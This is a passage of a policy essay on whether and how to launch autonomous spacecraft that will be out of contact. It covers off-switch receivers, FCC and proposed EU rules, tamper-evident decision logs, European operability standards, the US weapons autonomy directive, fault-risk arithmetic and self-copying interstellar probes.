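The simplest solution is a small receiver wired directly to the transmitter's power switch. IARU recommends that an off-switch work independently of all other systems on the craft, so the receiver should not depend on the main computer. Spirit's controllers did something similar when they sent a command that only hardware processed. The receiver should be able to turn the transmitter back on as well as off, or one complaint about interference could end the mission's telemetry for good. Engineers could test it thoroughly because it would have only these two functions.

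A false command could silence the craft too, so the receiver should accept only a long, secret code. If the receiver checked one random code every second for two years, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1.5% with a 32-bit code and about three in a trillion with a 64-bit code. The FCC requires operators to protect satellite commands against unauthorised use.

This receiver would leave every decision about the mission to the software, so it would be compatible with a test of autonomy. If Autonomy-1 has a receiver that AstroForge merely intends not to use, the craft may already comply. Designers could protect other operators from a failure like Galaxy 15's by adding a timer that switches the transmitter off after a long period without commands. This could deprive controllers of the telemetry they need for a rescue, so the timer would have to run long enough for them to try other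 remedies first.

### Rules on collisions

Switching off a transmitter does not change a spacecraft's path. Under the FCC's new rules, operators who receive a collision warning must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk. They must also name someone available at any hour who is "authorized and capable of making operational decisions".

An operator without a command link could warn the other operator and share its best prediction of the craft's path. That might satisfy the duty to take all possible steps, if the duty covers only the steps possible for that craft. But the person on call would have few operational decisions to make. If the other satellite also lacked thrusters or a working receiver, nobody could prevent the collision.

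The FCC also requires operators to share predictions of where their craft will be, including planned manoeuvres. Operators of a craft that chooses its own manoeuvres could do this only if it transmitted its plans early enough. If the craft had to give 24 hours' notice of every thruster firing, other operators would have time to react, but the craft could not use its thrusters to avoid a collision it detected an hour beforehand. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but it would also allow unannounced manoeuvres when the craft wrongly detected a danger.

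These rules assume that an operator can influence its craft or at least predict its path, but they do not expressly require every craft to accept steering commands. An operator could meet some of the rules with a craft that has no receiver. For example, a satellite in a low enough orbit will fall back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission, as the FCC requires, even if nobody commands it.

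### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Union may add its own requirements. On 25 June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act, which would create common rules on the safety, cybersecurity and sustainability of space activities (Nacimiento, 2026, *EU Space Act*). In May 2026, member states had not yet agreed which activities it would cover or how to treat craft with both civil and military uses (Office of Space Commerce, 2026, *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*). The Act was still not law by late November 2026.

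On 19 November the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the proposed EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). US officials met EU negotiators in Brussels the same day to oppose the proposal, as UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026) reports. The act would set rules for foreign satellites and conditions for selling data from space in the EU, so it could affect a US company with European customers.

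One of the committee's changes would allow some applications to count as approved if the authority did not decide within a set period, subject to exceptions. The authority could still order the operators of most satellites to correct problems it found later, but if nobody can command a craft, a missed deadline could remove the only useful opportunity for supervision. The exceptions should therefore cover craft without a command link, whatever the final act requires about such links.

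### Auditing decisions after contact returns

People who cannot approve a spacecraft's decisions while it is out of contact may still be able to review them afterwards. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes this for US military spacecraft under the name "deferred accountability". The craft would record every autonomous decision in a log, cryptographically secured so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. The chain of command would audit the log when contact returned.

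A common way to secure such a record is to link its entries:

1. Before acting, the craft records the time, its sensor readings, its estimate of the situation and the action it has chosen.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from this entry and the hash of the previous one.
3. When contact returns, it sends the latest hash with a digital signature, followed by the entries.
4. Auditors recalculate the hashes. If anyone has changed an entry, its hash and all the later ones will no longer match.

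The record could take weeks to send. A craft that stored 200 two-byte readings a minute during a silence as long as Rosetta's 957 days would collect about 551 megabytes. Sending that much would take almost 27 days at the 1,896 bits a second that Cassini used after safe mode. The craft should therefore send a summary of its important decisions first. If it has no receiver, designers have to choose the order of transmission before launch, and the craft has to repeat each part because nobody can ask it to resend what a ground station misses.

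An audit could provide the evidence needed for a claim under the Liability Convention and show engineers what to correct before the next launch. But a secure record can still contain false information. DART's record would have shown it backing away from its target at the moment of impact, and the hashes would have matched. Auditors would need an independent measurement to discover the error. With a learned model, auditors could see which readings went in and which action came out, but often not why those readings led to that action.

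The audit also depends on getting the record back. Radio scientists recovered only a few packets from STEREO-B's last contact, and a craft that breaks up may send nothing. Designers could reduce this problem by having the craft transmit its most important decisions as it makes them.

Even a complete record cannot undo a collision or restore wasted fuel, so The Space Review's article also proposes limiting in advance what a craft may decide alone and enforcing those limits with hardware locks. A craft that transmits but cannot receive would need such limits most. Its auditors could find a mistake on the first day, without waiting for contact to return, but they could not stop the craft from repeating it.

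## Should expected silence decide whether an autonomous system is launched?

The law leaves much of this decision to operators and the regulators who license them, so they have to decide how much weight to give expected silence. They could rule out a launch because nobody could correct a mistake. They could weigh the silence with other considerations, mainly who could be harmed. Or they could treat it as a reason to give the craft more autonomy, because the mission would fail without it. The second approach suits most spacecraft best, but ruling out a launch makes sense if the craft could quickly harm other people and has no safe way to wait for help.

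### The case for each position

The argument for a veto is that testing has limits and that people on the ground have often corrected what it missed. Postponing a launch also leaves the team free to change its mind later, which it cannot do once it has launched a craft it can never command.

A strict veto would ban too much, though, because every planetary mission is out of contact at some point and some vital manoeuvres happen too fast for Earth to help. Supporters of a veto would have to set a maximum length of silence, but DART collided with its target in under 11 hours and Rosetta survived 31 months. A narrower veto would cover only silence that the operator could easily have avoided, for example by fitting a receiver. It would have stopped DART and allowed Rosetta, which had too little sunlight to keep all its systems running.

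People who prefer to weigh silence alongside other factors start from the harm a mistake could do. A fault that would only destroy a probe in empty space could kill someone near a crewed station. Weighing also lets a regulator consider the value of the mission. But it depends on estimates of small risks, which nobody can measure well, and a team that wants to launch has a motive to choose favourable ones. The team would find it harder to argue its way past a veto based on silence alone. Regulators who weigh could reduce that bias by setting the acceptable risk before testing starts and having someone outside the project judge the results.

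The argument for more autonomy is that when controllers cannot reach a spacecraft, only its software can respond to a fault. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, makes a similar argument about weapons. According to the commentary, autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It places the important human judgement before a weapon is released.

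A craft that will be out of contact needs some autonomy, but the expected silence doesn't determine how much it needs or whether anyone should launch it. STEREO-A, for example, got through 105 days behind the Sun on fixed rules. The comparison with weapons is weaker for long missions, because someone who approves a probe may have to foresee the next ten years rather than the few minutes or hours after a weapon's release. Operators can sometimes add a relay satellite to shorten the silence, or save the difficult work for periods of contact.

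### How long a European craft must manage alone

European engineers design spacecraft around the expected length of silence. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from a joint body of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, sets two minimum periods without ground contact. The craft must continue its normal work throughout one period, even if a fault occurs that it is designed to work through, and must survive in safe mode for the other after a fault it cannot fix.

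Each mission chooses its own figures. For deep space, the standard gives ten days plus the length of the longest solar conjunction (when the Sun disrupts radio contact) as typical for normal work and as the recommended minimum for safe mode. That comes to 31 days for a mission with a three-week conjunction and 115 days for one with a 105-day conjunction like STEREO-A's.

The extra ten days matter because a fault could occur on the first day of the conjunction. The craft would then have to survive the whole conjunction, plus the time controllers need to diagnose the fault and send a remedy. With a safe mode that lasts this long, silence delays a rescue but does not prevent it, provided the craft can survive the fault in safe mode.

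The standard is much stricter about craft that nobody can command. It requires a craft to be commandable at any time, in every mode, with at least two receivers switched on and connected to different antennas. According to a note, the aim is to keep the craft commandable whichever way it is facing. "At any time" cannot mean that the radio link always works, since the standard also covers conjunctions, when the link can fail. Faults that the craft cannot handle must pass up a hierarchy with ground control at the top, and controllers must be able to switch off each autonomous function. A craft without a receiver would break all of these requirements.

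Even so, this does not rule out a launch, because ECSS expects each mission to adapt the standard to its needs. A project could remove the rules on receivers, but it would have to defend that choice to its customer or funder.

The standard also gives limited support to the argument for more autonomy. It describes four levels: control mainly from the ground, stored commands, responses to events, and software that replans the mission to meet goals. But it does not tie any of these levels to how long a craft must operate without contact. A craft that does simple work could operate alone for a long time on a stored list of commands, much as Voyager 2's backup mission would have done.

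### What US weapons policy says about lost contact

Military planners have faced a similar question, though their systems are meant to harm people. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) does not apply to unarmed craft, so it is only an analogy for most spacecraft.

In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and attack new targets on its own. It could still attack targets that an authorised person had already selected.

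A spacecraft could follow a similar rule. During a silence, it would be allowed to continue approved work and protect itself, but not to begin certain irreversible actions, such as approaching another satellite, unless someone had approved that action beforehand. This would suit a craft that can safely wait, but not a lander on its way down.

The 2023 edition omits the 2012 rule and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. But it requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so if it has also lost contact, it must end the attack.

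Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that tests have shown people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This comes close to the argument for a veto, because it makes the ability to correct mistakes a condition of release. However, a military that finds a fault in one missile can reprogram the rest of its stock even if it cannot reach the one in flight, while the builder of a single probe without a receiver has no others to correct.

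In other respects, the directive favours weighing risk against military need. It calls for an acceptable level of risk that still lets the mission succeed, and explains that this is not the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything. It also allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

This text may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

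### What six months of silence costs

An invented example shows how much difference controllers can make. Suppose a craft has an average of two serious faults a year, and its software handles 95% of them. It is about to spend six months out of contact. Let *n* be the average number of faults in that time and *c* the share the software handles. As before, *g* is the share of the rest from which controllers could rescue the craft. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of losing the craft is

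1 − e^(−*n*(1 − *c*)(1 − *g*))

Here *n* is 1 and *c* is 0.95. Without help from the ground, *g* is zero and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%. If controllers could rescue the craft from 80% of the faults its software cannot handle, the chance would fall to about 1%. Silence therefore adds nearly four percentage points, minus any risk the controllers' mistakes would have added.

| Length of silence | Chance of loss without controllers | Chance of loss if controllers could rescue 80% |
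|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 years | 18% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 63% | 18% |

On these figures, two years alone are as risky as ten years with controllers.

To reduce the six-month risk to 1% without controllers, the software would have to handle 99% of faults. Engineers could try to show that it does by introducing faults in tests, but by the testing bound, the software would have to handle 299 realistic faults in a row.

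A long-lasting safe mode may be easier to achieve. Suppose the craft can survive for 60 days after a fault its software cannot fix, and controllers need ten days to rescue it once contact returns. They can then rescue it only if the fault occurs in the last 50 days of the six-month silence, a little over a quarter of the total. This lowers the risk from 4.9% to about 3.8%. If the craft could survive for the whole silence plus ten days, as the European standard recommends for conjunctions, the risk would return to about 1% despite the silence.

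### When the same risk is acceptable

In this example, the extra risk is the same for a cheap probe and an expensive one, but the expected loss rises with the price of the craft. An added 3.9% risk of losing a $3.5 million craft, such as AstroForge's Odin, means an average loss of about $136,000. For a $1 billion craft, the average loss is about $39 million. If a command link and its staff cost $2 million, the owner of the expensive craft should clearly pay for them, but the owner of the cheaper one might reasonably decide not to.

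If the mission can fly only in silence, the choice is between a 95% chance of success and no mission. Many scientists would accept those odds, and AstroForge accepted much worse ones for Odin. Silence alone is a poor reason to refuse such a mission if only the operator and its funders would bear the loss from a failure.

The calculation changes when other people share the risk. Suppose one in 50 of the faults the craft cannot survive would send it into another spacecraft. The chance of a collision during the silence is then about 0.1%, or 0.02% with controllers. An operator that counted only its own losses would ignore both figures. If people were aboard the other spacecraft, a 0.1% chance of hitting it would probably be unacceptable however cheap or valuable the mission was.

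The answer can also change when one fault both damages the craft and misleads its protection software, as on STEREO-B. The 95% figure assumes that the software usually works when something else breaks. If a tenth of faults also mislead the software, and it handles only half of those, the risk over six months nearly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.1%. To guard against such faults, the European standard requires fault detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors.

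In other cases, a fault also cuts the radio link, which makes controllers less valuable. If this is true of half the faults they could have fixed, they can rescue the craft from only 40% of the faults its software cannot handle. The risk with controllers then rises from 1% to 3%, so doing without them adds only about two percentage points. A regulator who wants a command link for safety should therefore ask whether it would still work after the faults that matter most.

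In a fleet, a single shared fault can destroy many craft. If ten craft each have an independent 4.9% chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten is less than one in ten trillion. But if they all run the same software, and it has a 1% chance of containing a fatal date error like the one suspected on Deep Impact, the chance of losing all ten is at least 1%. Controllers who are in contact with the craft can learn from the first failure and protect the rest, as Spirit's team did for Opportunity. An operator can get some of the same benefit without contact by launching one craft well before the others.

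### Tests a reviewer could apply

A reviewer should first ask whether the silence is necessary. If a simple receiver or a different schedule would remove most of it at little cost, the operator should have to explain why it has not made the change. If the silence is necessary, five tests cover most of what the reviewer needs to check.

| Test | Question for the operator | Answer that counts against launch |
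|---|---|---|
| Length of silence | How many faults do you expect before contact returns? | Many more than the craft has been shown to handle |
| Number of decisions | How many decisions depend on an estimate that the craft cannot check? | Too many for the available test evidence |
| Time from error to harm | How soon could a mistake become irreversible? | Before the craft could detect and correct it |
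| Safe state | Can the craft wait safely until contact returns without needing a reply? | No, or not for long enough |
| Exposure of others | Who else could the craft harm? | People who have not agreed to the risk |

The reviewer should consider the answers together rather than simply add up scores, because a good answer to one question can make another much less important. If a dormant probe makes few decisions and can wait safely, ten years of silence matters mainly because parts wear out. A repair craft working beside a crewed station might be silent for only an hour, but a mistake could do harm within seconds, and drifting might be no safer than steering.

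If nobody outside the project could be harmed, the operator and its funders can reasonably accept a high risk, as long as they know what the risk is. If others could be harmed but the craft has a safe state, the reviewer should ask for strong evidence that the craft can reach that state and stay in it. Expected silence should block a launch only if others could be harmed quickly and the craft has no safe state. In that case, the reviewer should refuse the launch unless controllers can intervene in time or the operator can keep the craft away from other people.

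AstroForge's Autonomy-1 will operate in Earth orbit, so the risk to others is likely to matter more than the length of its mission. That risk depends largely on whether the craft has thrusters. Without them, a wrong decision by the Solo model could ruin the mission or cause radio interference, but it could hardly steer the craft into another satellite.

A reviewer should also use the highest risk consistent with the test evidence, not the operator's best estimate. Suppose that engineers introduce 60 faults in tests and the software handles 57. The estimated share of unhandled faults is 5%, which gives the 4.9% risk in the example. But with so few tests, the true share could be as high as 12.4% at 95% confidence, which would make the risk nearly 12%. If that is too high, the team needs more tests or a safer design.

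Directive 3000.09 requires one senior review before full development and another before a weapon enters service. Spacecraft projects could do the same, since adding a receiver or a longer-lasting safe mode is much easier while the craft is still being designed. The directive also requires a new review if the system's algorithms, mission or environment change substantially. For a spacecraft, a much longer silence than the one reviewers approved should count as such a change.

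### Probes to other stars

The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.4 light-years away, so a probe there would wait almost nine years for a reply from Earth. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter consider what such a probe would have to do alone. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) quotes their view that astronomers would probably study the target well before launch, so the probe could have specific goals. It would still have to make some decisions itself when it met unexpected conditions, equipment failed, or several smaller probes competed for resources such as communications.

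Most of the journey would involve few decisions. According to Centauri Dreams, Hein and Baxter assume that a probe with advanced AI would keep the AI switched off on the way because it would have no power source to run it. The difficult decisions would come on arrival, when the probe would have to enter a complicated orbit and release its smaller probes long before Earth could respond.

A command link would still be useful for slow problems. Hein and Baxter suggest sending improved AI software to a probe after launch, which would let engineers correct some mistakes discovered decades later. A single such probe could be acceptable by the reviewer's tests, despite the extreme silence. As far as anyone knows, there is nobody at its destination to harm, and people on Earth would lose only the probe if it failed.

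Hein and Baxter also describe "Ambassador" probes, which would make contact with other civilisations. These could affect beings who had no say in the launch, and Centauri Dreams argues that such a launch would need complex policy discussion first.

Self-copying probes are harder to justify because a mistake could spread. The engineer Robert Freitas proposed a probe called REPRO that would use local materials to build a copy of itself every 500 years. If every copy did the same, and travel took no time, there would be 1,048,576 (2²⁰) probes after 10,000 years. If each act of copying had a one in a million chance of introducing a dangerous fault, such as ignoring a limit on where the probe may mine, the chance of at least one faulty copy by then would be about 65%. Engineers would need about three million faultless copies to show with 95% confidence that the chance per copy was no higher than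 one in a million.

Hein and Baxter think self-copying machines pose considerable engineering challenges, and suggest that a probe might at first make only some of its own parts. This could also be a safety measure. If every new probe needed one component that only people on Earth could make, the probes could not multiply without further launches.

Engineers could instead adapt the 2012 weapons rule so that a probe starts a new copy only after reporting its condition and receiving signed permission from Earth. If people on Earth stopped replying, the copying would stop. At Alpha Centauri, the wait of almost nine years for a reply would add less than 2% to a 500-year copying cycle. At 1,000 light-years, the wait would be 2,000 years, or four cycles.

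The weak point is the part of the probe that checks for permission. If a copying error disabled that check, the probe would no longer wait, and its copies would probably inherit the fault. They would multiply faster than probes that still waited, and Earth could not make them obey a command. Engineers would have to prevent that error in every copy, including those built thousands of years after the last test on Earth.
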